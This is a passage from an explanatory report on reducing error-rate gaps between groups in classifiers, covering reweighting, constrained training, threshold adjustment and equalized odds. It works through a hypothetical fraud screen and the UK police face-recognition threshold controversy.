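Removing the customer's country from the model's inputs seldom closes a gap, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) give the example of a US zip code, which often correlates with race, in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*.

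Suppose that 90 per cent of customers in country B pay by mobile wallet, compared with 10 per cent in country A, and that within each country the payment method is unrelated to fraud. A model trained only on the payment method will estimate a fraud rate of 14.7 per cent for wallet users and 10.1 per cent for other customers. Its average score will be 14.3 per cent in country B and 10.6 per cent in country A. This one correlated input restores more than a third of the 10-point difference in scores that the country column would have produced, and dozens of such inputs could restore nearly all of it.

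Deleting the column can also increase errors. If large transfers at night signal fraud in country A but are ordinary in country B, a model given the country as an input can learn both patterns. Without that input, it will mostly learn country A's pattern, because country A supplies ten of every eleven accounts.

In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) left race and ethnicity out of a model that predicts which kidney patients will progress to kidney failure. Even without this information, the model identified 38 per cent of the white patients who progressed but only 19 per cent of the Asian patients who did.

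### Collecting more data for the worse-served group

If country B's error rate is still falling as its training data grow, the company should draw new accounts there at random, label them as carefully as those from country A, and hold some back for testing. This assumes the company can get more accounts like those it will screen. A hospital that has already used all its own records has to add records from other hospitals, which can make a group's results worse, as the earlier intensive-care example showed.

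Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which source to add: the one with the largest share of patients from the group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients most resemble those at the target hospital. None reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. The choice still mattered, since on average adding the best available source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points and adding the worst lowered it by 4.1.

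A better guide was the difference between the share of a group predicted to have the condition and the share that has it. When new data shrank this difference, accuracy for minority groups tended to rise. The measure can mislead, however, because false positives and missed cases cancel each other out. The fraud screen flags 22 per cent of accounts in country B, where 20 per cent are fraudulent, a difference of 2 points. In country A the difference is 2.5 points, so by this measure the screen works better in country B, although it makes more of both kinds of error there. It is safer to retrain the screen with each candidate source and compare both error rates on country B accounts held back from training.

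After adding data, Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models using 200 held-back patients. For patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", this increased the largest gain from 6.1 to 8.7 points, but also increased the largest loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points. A sample of 200 patients is therefore a weak basis for recalibrating a model for a small group.

If real cases are too rare or too expensive to label, a company can generate artificial ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used image-generating models to add synthetic medical images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data. This assumes the generator was trained on enough real examples of a group to reproduce its distinguishing features. If the generator learned a distorted picture of the group, the synthetic images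 will repeat the distortion.

### Reweighting examples

Reweighting changes how much each existing account counts in training. An error on an account with a weight of 5 adds five times as much to the total that training minimises as the same error on an account with a weight of 1. Copying accounts from the smaller group (oversampling) or discarding accounts from the larger one (undersampling) has much the same effect. The table shows three common sets of weights for the fraud data, each adding up to 11,000.

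| | Accounts | Equal weight for each country | Same fraud rate in each country | Equal weight for all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, honest | 9,000 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Country A, fraudulent | 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.75 |
| Country B, honest | 800 | 5.5 | 1.11 | 3.44 |
| Country B, fraudulent | 200 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 13.75 |

The first set suits a model that has neglected country B because it is small. The second removes the statistical link between country and fraud, using the formula

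weight = (accounts in the country × accounts with that outcome) ÷ (all accounts × accounts in the country with that outcome)

This method equalises selection rates, not error rates. It halves the weight of fraud cases in country B, where the screen already misses too many, so the screen could raise fewer false alarms there but miss even more fraud.

The third set makes fraud half of the weighted data, so the model's scores will be far too high and the company must recalibrate them or raise the threshold. It also gives the 200 fraudulent accounts so much weight that all 11,000 accounts carry only about as much information as 2,170 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). The model may then memorise the peculiarities of those 200 frauds instead of learning what fraud in country B looks like.

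Reweighting takes little computation and works with almost any training software, but the company has to guess the weights in advance. When Agarwal and colleagues tried the second set of weights on standard datasets, accuracy was good for the gap in selection rates that remained, but that gap was often substantial. New gaps can also appear once a model is in use, as they did with a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam had reweighted.

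### Training under a constraint

The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues reduces a fairness problem to a series of ordinary training runs, correcting the weights after each run.

1. **Set the limit.** The company might require each country's true and false positive rates to be within 1 percentage point of the rates for all customers. As *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, points out, the gap between two groups can be up to twice this limit, because one group may be above the overall rate and the other below it.
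2. **Turn the limit into costs on individual errors.** At first every error costs 1. If the false positive rate in country B is too high, the method raises the cost of flagging an honest account there and slightly lowers it in country A.
3. **Retrain an ordinary classifier** with these costs as weights on the accounts.
4. **Update the costs.** The method measures the new classifier's error rates, presses harder on any limit it breaks and eases off the others, then returns to step 3.
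5. **Combine the classifiers.** When further rounds would bring little improvement, the result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained so far. For each new customer, the system picks one of them at random and follows its decision.

The change in cost for an honest account in country B is

added cost = pressure × (all accounts ÷ honest accounts in B − all accounts ÷ all honest accounts)

With a pressure of 0.04, the increase is 0.04 × (13.75 − 1.12) = 0.51, so the penalty for a false positive in country B rises to 1.51. In country A, it falls to 0.96. The 800 increases and the 9,000 reductions cancel out, so the total penalty for flagging every honest account stays the same.

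The mixture can meet a limit that no single classifier in it meets. Suppose one classifier has a false positive rate of 5 per cent in country A and 10 per cent in country B, and another has 6 per cent in A and 4 per cent in B. If the system uses the first for two customers in every seven and the second for the rest, both countries have a false positive rate of 5.7 per cent.

If the pressure in this example rises above 0.89, the penalty for flagging an honest account in country A becomes negative. The method then trains the classifier to flag such accounts, which is levelling down. The company should therefore check each country's error rates before and after applying the method, not just the gap.

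Agarwal and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling error, the method finds nearly the most accurate mixture of classifiers of the chosen type that meets the limit. The sampling error depends on the size of the smallest group, and the limit on missed fraud in country B is enforced using only 200 accounts. On held-out data from four standard datasets, the method generally matched or beat reweighting, relabelling training examples near the threshold, and adjusting thresholds afterwards. It requires people's group membership only during training, whereas adjusting thresholds also requires it for every later decision.

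Choosing a classifier at random is hard to defend to a customer, who might get a different answer by applying again. The mixture also requires storing every classifier. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fair training with imbalanced data, notes that this is less feasible for very large models. The alternative is a grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties and keeps the single best classifier. This is practical for two groups, but equalized odds with four groups would require searching in six dimensions.

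### A kidney-disease model for several groups

Most of these methods were designed for one disadvantaged group. Nakamoto and colleagues studied three, comparing the model's true positive rates for Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients with its rate for white patients. They used US primary-care records of 67,901 high-risk patients, of whom 2,817 had kidney failure in 2019.

Instead of setting a maximum gap, they put a price on it. The training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus a penalty for each group, which grows as the group's true cases get lower predicted risks than those of white patients. As in the reductions method, the penalty becomes a weight on individual cases:

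weight of a case in a penalised group = 1 + penalty × people in the group ÷ cases in the group

With a penalty of 0.1 for country B, each fraud there would count as 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 200 = 1.5. Each fraud in country A, the comparison group, would count as 0.9, and each honest account as 1. The researchers tried random combinations of penalties, scored each on held-back data by combining lost accuracy with the remaining gaps, and kept the one with the best score. The table compares several of their results with results from the standard reductions software.

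| Training | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap, Black patients | Gap, Hispanic non-white patients | Gap, Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Penalties, gaps weighted by group size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Penalties, gaps weighted equally | 95% | 32% | 4 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Reductions, looser limit | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
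| Reductions, tighter limit | 95% | 4% | 4 points | 0 | 1 point |
| Reductions, grid search | 40% | 83% | 0 | 0 | 17 points |

Weighting by group size closed the gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients without lowering the true positive rate, but left most of the gap for Asian patients. The Asian group had only 1,434 patients, about 100 of them with kidney failure, so it made up only about 12 per cent of the weighted score. Giving the groups equal weight reduced the Asian group's gap to 4 points, but the model caught fewer cases overall.

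The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study's figures conflict. Another of its tables gives the unpenalised model a true positive rate of 38 per cent for both Black and white patients, which is hard to reconcile with a 6-point gap.

With its looser limit, the reductions method achieved equality by missing 86 per cent of cases. A model that misses so many is useless for finding patients who need treatment, but accuracy rose because 96 per cent of patients did not have kidney failure. The comparison probably put the reductions method at a disadvantage, because by default it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. The penalised models flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, which allowed many more false alarms for each case found. A company that uses the standard software for a rare outcome should first set how heavily each type of error counts.

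### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average error over all accounts. The two countries each start with half of the weight. After each round, the method shifts weight towards the country with the higher average error, and shifts more when the difference is larger. If the average error is 0.2 in country A and 0.4 in country B, one round might change the weights from 50 per cent each to 45 per cent for A and 55 per cent for B. Training continues with the new weights until the worst group stops improving.

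The company can target a particular kind of error by dividing the groups further, for example by treating honest accounts in country B as a separate group. No one has to choose a maximum gap, but the method assumes that the worst group's errors can be reduced. If the recorded features contain little useful information about customers in country B, or investigators have mislabelled many of them, the error there will stay high however much weight the group gets. The method will keep moving weight to country B, which makes the screen worse in country A for almost no gain in country B.

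### Removing group information from the model's internal representation

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and bases its prediction on them. Networks that analyze X-rays can encode a patient's race, sex and age in these numbers even though no one trained them to. They may then use group membership as a shortcut, for example by treating signs of youth as evidence against heart disease.

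The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains one network to predict the disease and a second to predict the patient's group from the first network's representation. It also trains the first network to make the second fail. If the second network can do no better than chance, the representation should contain little information about the group.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first posted the best-known test of this approach as *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). For the published version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), they trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They used ordinary training, resampling, worst-group training, two kinds of adversarial training and a general technique for making models more robust. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between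 patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap, and the resulting models ranked X-rays about as well as before. Resampling helped in some cases.

The gains did not carry over reliably to X-rays from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a finding and a patient trait. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. One reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rates by different amounts for different groups. An ordinary model trained on X-rays from California had almost no gap between men and women in how often it declared ill patients healthy. In Boston, this error rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points.

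Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose representation contained the least group information led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This result seemed to support removing group information as a general policy.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) later qualified that conclusion in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They distinguish between removing group information overall and removing it separately among people with and without the condition. If base rates differ, overall removal makes the error rates unequal, because a screen using a representation that contains no information about the country must flag the same share of accounts in both countries. It also makes some mistakes unavoidable. If the share is 14 per cent, even the best possible screen would miss 60 frauds in country B (6 per cent of accounts there)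 and flag 400 honest accounts in country A (4 per cent). Whatever share is flagged, these two percentages must add up to at least the 10-point difference in base rates.

Removal within each outcome requires only that frauds look alike in the two countries and that honest accounts do too, which leads to equal error rates. To exaggerate the difference in base rates, the researchers dropped half of the positive cases from one group. The table shows the equalized-odds gap after this change, which summarizes the differences in true and false positive rates.

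| Prediction | Ordinary training | Group information removed overall | Removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, US census | 28 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| Occupation, Dutch census | 5 points | 31 points | 3 points |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 8 points | 14 points | 1 point |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 15 points | 11 points | 4 points |
| Crime in US communities | 20 points | 28 points | 28 points |
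| Fluid in the lungs, X-rays | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Enlarged heart, X-rays | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |

Removal within each outcome did best except on the crime data, where part of one group had fewer than 80 records. Overall removal widened the gap in four of the seven cases but halved it for X-rays. Parikh and colleagues found that no method removed the information completely. They suggest that earlier benefits came from this partial removal, which discourages a model from relying on shortcuts. That would reconcile their results with the Boston study. It also means that being able to guess a patient's group from a representation does not prove that a model is unfair.

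Removal within each outcome has its own drawbacks. If disease tends to be more severe in one group, the method hides that difference by making the group's cases look like everyone else's. It can also worsen calibration. For fluid in the lungs, the average predicted risk missed the true rate by different amounts for men and women, and that difference grew from 1 to 7 points.

### Searching among equally accurate models

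Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. Retraining the fraud screen with a different random seed might produce the same overall accuracy but a different gap, so the company could train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap. Researchers call a set of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how far such a search could go. They treated a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions and started from the most accurate list. Reversing a decision about someone whose true probability is *p* changes the expected accuracy by

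accuracy lost = |2*p* − 1| ÷ number of people

Reversing near-even decisions therefore lowers accuracy very little. On two of three standard datasets, removing the whole gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and on the third by slightly more than 2 points. Models picked at random from the same set were far less fair than the best one. On a German credit dataset, when accuracy was allowed to fall by 2 points, only about one random model in 40 reduced the gap by 46 per cent or more.

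These results show what is possible in principle, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may be unable to produce some of the models. For selection rates, their procedure reverses the decisions closest to the threshold in each group. This effectively gives each group its own threshold, so it provides little evidence of what retraining alone can achieve.

Equal accuracy can also hide a worse balance of errors. Suppose 40 of the flagged accounts in country B each have a 55 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If the screen stopped flagging them, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.04 points. About 18 honest customers would keep their accounts, reducing country B's false positive rate from 10 to 7.75 per cent. But the screen would miss about 22 more frauds, reducing the true positive rate from 70 to 59 per cent.

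A developer also needs to know when to stop. A less discriminatory alternative can decide a US discrimination case, and there is always another model to train. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which they first posted in December 2025, propose a stopping rule. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training one more:

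expected benefit ≤ largest plausible chance of beating the best model so far × largest plausible improvement if it does

The chance of beating the best model so far shrinks as the search goes on. With 95 per cent confidence, it is at most 11 per cent after 60 models and 7 per cent after 100. The search can stop when this chance falls below a threshold set in advance, based on the cost of training a model and the value of a smaller gap.

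Suppose the best gap so far is 4 points and the company will stop when it expects another model to reduce the gap by less than 0.1 points. Without further assumptions, the next model could remove the whole gap, so the company would need to train about 350 models. If it can assume that very fair models are no more common than slightly less fair ones, the largest plausible improvement is halved and about 160 models are enough.

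In practice the gains became very small much sooner. Hays and colleagues retrained standard models on credit, employment and mortgage data. After about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than 10, each additional model reduced the gap in selection rates by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule also works for error rates, since it applies to any measure with fixed limits.

The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. Different features, better labels or a fairness constraint might narrow the gap further, and Dai and colleagues' results suggest that a deliberate search usually would. The smallest gap among many models is also partly due to chance, so the company should measure the chosen model's gap again on accounts it didn't use in the search.

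### Classifiers built from language models

A company can also classify cases by describing each one to a language model and asking for a decision. If it can't retrain the model, it can still ask for several answers to each case and change how it combines them. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a second model that scores the reasoning behind each answer, so that answers with fairer reasoning count for more than they would in a majority vote.

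The second model learned from text written by Llama 3 models, and the researchers then used it with a different model, Mistral-7B. On COMPAS data and on a task that uses people's biographies, it improved fairness overall and raised accuracy by more than 10 per cent. But on COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates was larger than with majority voting, and the overall result was better only because of a bigger improvement in false positives. The method would therefore be a poor choice where missed cases do the most harm. Mistral-7B is small and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the results may differ for those models.

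Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, allows more direct correction. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests this on models that interpret medical images and answer in text. Correcting for one trait usually narrowed the gap for that trait but worsened the results for other traits. For example, correcting for age made the results for sex worse. Correcting for age, sex and race together gave more balanced results.

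Some methods with no fairness correction appeared to do better on age and race, largely because they performed much worse overall and so had smaller gaps. The scores in these tests combine the quality of the answers with the gap between groups, so they don't show whether false positives or missed cases became more equal. Before relying on a fairness correction, a hospital would need to measure both error rates for every trait, including those the correction did not target.

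## Narrowing a gap by changing decision thresholds

An organisation that can't retrain a model can still change how the model's scores become decisions, a method engineers call post-processing. UK police forces can't retrain the face recognition software they use to search for suspects because it comes from private companies. In 2024 police chiefs raised the software's decision threshold to reduce a gap in errors between groups, then reversed the change the following month.

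### One threshold for everyone

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can search the database for similar faces. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on Cognitec's software, which performs the searches. The software scores stored photographs by their similarity to the officer's picture and returns the highest-scoring ones above a threshold.

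To measure its errors by group, NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers posed for custody-style pictures, for a smartphone and for an ordinary camera, and took selfies. NPL built a test database from about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups, and added one custody-style picture of each volunteer. It then ran two sets of searches:

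- In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's own picture. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that returned it in first or second place and above the threshold.
- In 3,914 searches, NPL left the volunteer's picture out, so any face the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned one.

With no threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the software ranks faces almost perfectly for every group. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns strangers. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

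| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 | True positive rate at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
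| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, almost one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a stranger, while no such search for a white man did. The false positive rate was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 or over. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but opened a gap in missed matches, at 17 per cent for Black men and 1 per cent for Asian men.

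Most of the benefit comes from raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. For every 1,000 searches of each kind for Black women, this prevents 87 false results and loses 14 correct ones. Raising it further to 0.90 prevents only 12 more false results and loses another 79 correct ones.

Some of these rates are based on very few people. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their false positive rate of 9.9 per cent runs from about 5 to 15 per cent. The white rate of 0.04 per cent probably reflects a single false match in about 1,600 searches. A large difference between Black and white women is therefore well supported, but one more false match for a white woman would roughly halve the ratio of almost 100 to 1.

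These thresholds also apply only to this program. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that some live police cameras use a threshold of 0.6, but NPL warns that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable.

### Who a false match harms

A false match harms the person whose stored photograph the software returns, who may become a suspect, rather than the unidentified person police are searching for. POST notes that the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In what appears to be the same case, Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the crime took place 100 miles away. Police held the man's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him.

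The people returned by mistake usually have the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search picture. NPL estimated who would be the top candidate in searches for people who are not in its test database, assuming the search pictures had the same mix of groups as recent arrests. The table converts NPL's results into the number of wrong top candidates per 1,000 searches.

| Group | Share of arrests | Wrong top candidates, no threshold | Wrong top candidates, threshold of 0.70 |
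|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 40 | 5 |
| Asian men | 7% | 190 | 35 |
| Black women | 1% | 40 | 12 |
| Black men | 9% | 100 | 21 |
| White women | 13% | 160 | 18 |
| White men | 69% | 470 | 38 |

The threshold reduces the number of wrong top candidates in every group, but the reduction is larger for white men (92 per cent) than for Black women (about 70 per cent). Asian men are wrong top candidates almost as often as white men, though police arrest nearly ten times as many white men.

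Part of that imbalance comes from the test database, which held equal numbers of faces from each group. If the real database has the same mix as the arrests, it contains about 13 million pictures of white men and 190,000 of Black women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A search of more faces is more likely to find a lookalike, so false positives are probably more common in real use at any given threshold. The increase should be greatest for white men. NPL's test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm treats groups differently, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap in real searches.

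### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, according to its documents. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

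The fall was much larger than expected from NPL's results. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 per cent of correct matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' and every earlier match had been correct, the same change would have reduced the share only from 56 to about 52 per cent. Either many of the lost matches were wrong, so police lost little of value, or correct matches score much lower when the picture comes from CCTV, so police lost many real leads. Following up a random sample of the lost matches would have shown which explanation was right.

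The Home Office published NPL's results in December 2025. It said that, at the setting police use, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report that neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would reveal the current threshold. But the Home Office also said that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at that setting. In NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was about 10 per cent or higher.

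The official defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts. The Home Office said that police had reissued their training and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the week before, despite regular contact.

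The government has also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's tests reports that some of the algorithm's settings are highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups. That is encouraging, but whether a difference is significant depends partly on the size of the test. Police still have to choose one of those settings and keep to it when it produces fewer leads.

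Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises press coverage of the inspectorate's November 2026 report. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without enough further checks, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

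According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate reported that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. If the searches are comparable with those of 2024, this high a match rate suggests that police have not returned to the stricter threshold.

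No law sets the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that police forces take different approaches to ensuring that their systems perform well. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectorate's findings, announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

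### Separate thresholds for each group

When a gap exists only because one group's scores are shifted, separate thresholds can remove it without making the model any worse at telling people apart. The fraud model scores one country's accounts 10 points higher than comparable accounts in another, so a threshold of 60 in the first country and 50 in the second would treat comparable accounts alike.

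The face search is close to this case because it ranks the right person first for almost everyone but gives strangers higher scores in some groups than in others. The table compares three rules using NPL's figures, weighting the six combinations of ethnicity and sex equally.

| Rule | Average false positive rate | Highest in any group | Average true positive rate | Lowest in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
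| 0.80 for everyone | 3.1% | 9.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| 0.85 for everyone | 0.3% | 1.2% | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| 0.85 for Asian people and Black women, 0.80 for others | 0.4% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

The third rule prevents nearly as many false positives as a threshold of 0.85 for everyone and loses far fewer correct matches. This comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the thresholds were chosen and judged on the same results and so partly fit chance differences in them. The rule would need to be tested on new volunteers.

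The fraud screen is a harder case because it separates fraud from honest use less well in country B. Suppose the company raises the threshold there until the false positive rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, matching country A, and the true positive rate falls from 70 to 55 per cent. The screen now flags 40 honest customers in country B instead of 80, but it misses 90 frauds instead of 60. The gap in true positive rates between the countries grows from 10 to 25 points.

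### Matching both error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to equalise both error rates without retraining. Their method achieves equalized odds by overriding some of the model's decisions at random. For each country, the company chooses two probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that the system keeps a flag.
- *q* is the chance that it flags an account that the screen had passed.

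A fraudulent account can now end up flagged in two ways. The screen catches it and the system keeps the flag, or the screen misses it and the system flags it at random. The same applies to an honest account, so the new rates are

new true positive rate = *p* × true positive rate + *q* × (1 − true positive rate)

new false positive rate = *p* × false positive rate + *q* × (1 − false positive rate)

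With the higher threshold, country B has a true positive rate of 55 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Country A starts at 80 and 5 per cent, so to match country B it needs

0.80*p* + 0.20*q* = 0.55

0.05*p* + 0.95*q* = 0.05

The second equation gives *p* = 1 − 19*q*. Substituting this into the first gives 0.80 − 15*q* = 0.55, so *q* is 0.0167 and *p* is 0.683. The system keeps about 68.3 per cent of country A's flags and flags about 1.7 per cent of its unflagged accounts at random.

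| Country A | Fraudulent accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 800 | 450 |
| Flags dropped at random | −253 | −142 |
| Flags added at random | +3 | +142 |
| Flagged in the end | 550 | 450 |

The screen now misses 450 frauds in country A instead of 200. Missing these 250 extra frauds does not reduce the total number of honest customers frozen, because the system releases about 142 honest customers and freezes another 142 whom the screen had cleared.

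The random flags do nothing useful against fraud. If the company kept 68.75 per cent of the original flags and added none, country A would have the required true positive rate of 55 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.4 per cent. Adding random flags raises the false positive rate back to 5 per cent so that honest customers in country A fare no better than those in country B, which is a clear case of levelling down.

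The company can choose a different pair of rates. The full method is to compare every pair that both countries can reach and choose the one with the lowest expected cost. The table compares some of the options, using the earlier figures of €100 for a wrongful freeze and €400 for a missed fraud.

| Rule | Rates in A (false positive, true positive) | Rates in B | Honest customers flagged | Frauds missed | Total harm |
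|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 5%, 80% | 10%, 70% | 530 | 260 | €157,000 |
| Higher threshold in B only | 5%, 80% | 5%, 55% | 490 | 290 | €165,000 |
| Both rates equal, higher threshold in B | 5%, 55% | 5%, 55% | 490 | 540 | €265,000 |
| Both rates equal, current threshold in B | 10%, 70% | 10%, 70% | 980 | 360 | €242,000 |

There are two ways to equalise both rates. The cheaper one makes the screen worse in country A and leaves it unchanged in country B, so nobody in either country would gain. An optimiser set up only to minimise the cost of meeting the requirement would select this option.

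Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a milder requirement, equal opportunity, which equalises only the rate at which deserving people get the good outcome. In the fraud screen, the deserving people are honest customers and the good outcome is keeping access to their accounts, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Raising the threshold in country B achieves this without any random decisions. This is the better choice if the company is mainly concerned about honest customers losing access to their money, though the company still has to justify the 30 extra frauds it would miss.

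Random decisions are as hard to defend here as in the reductions method. Even if the company kept the same random draw for each account, so that applying again made no difference, it would still have to tell roughly 142 honest customers in country A that chance alone had selected them.

### Errors in the group data

Using separate thresholds requires data on each person's group for every decision. Suppose the company uses the higher threshold for country B, but its records wrongly place 160 of the 800 honest customers there in country A. The screen applies country A's lower threshold to these 160 and flags 10 per cent of them, or 16. It flags 5 per cent of the other 640, or 32. The actual false positive rate in country B is therefore 48 ÷ 800, or 6 per cent.

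The company would not see the remaining gap, because its records count the 160 customers towards the wrong country. It would measure false positive rates of 5.0 per cent in country B and 5.1 per cent in country A, but those customers would still face the old rate of 10 per cent. Checking a sample of records against identity documents would reveal the problem.

Inferring groups from surnames is riskier when setting thresholds than when measuring error rates. An audit can sometimes use probabilities and correct its totals, but a threshold applies to each person individually, so a wrong guess can change the decision about that person. A more lenient threshold for one group also gives people a reason to falsify their records. Fraudsters who learn that the screen is less strict in country B will try to open their accounts there.

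In a police search, the suspect is unidentified, so an officer choosing a threshold by the suspect's ethnicity would have to guess it from what may be a blurred picture. A threshold based on the ethnicity recorded with each stored photograph would avoid the guess and would apply directly to the people whom a false match harms. But NPL sorted its error rates by the group of the person in the search picture, so police would need new measurements to set such thresholds.

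Even with perfect records, the company has to estimate each threshold from a sample. A false positive rate of 5 per cent measured on 800 honest customers has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. For a group with 80 honest customers, the margin would be almost 5 points, so a threshold set for that group could easily create a new gap.

### Whether group thresholds are legal

When groups have different thresholds, two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of the group they belong to. Many laws prohibit this when the groups are defined by race or sex, even if the aim is to reduce a gap in error rates.

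In the 1980s, some US public employment offices ranked job applicants' test scores within each racial group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs in employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently on these grounds or, with limited exceptions, because of age.

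Courts have tolerated some use of sex in prediction models. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's claim that COMPAS violated his right to due process by using gender, reasoning that including gender made the scores more accurate. Because the decision rested on accuracy, it gives little support to a threshold chosen to equalise error rates.

**United Kingdom.** Under the Equality Act, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination, and an organisation generally cannot justify it by citing a good aim. A face search that needed a score of 0.85 to return a Black woman and 0.80 to return a white woman would expose white women to police attention on weaker evidence. The Act does allow proportionate "positive action" to help a group overcome a disadvantage, typically through targeted training or outreach, but a different threshold for police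 matches probably would not qualify.

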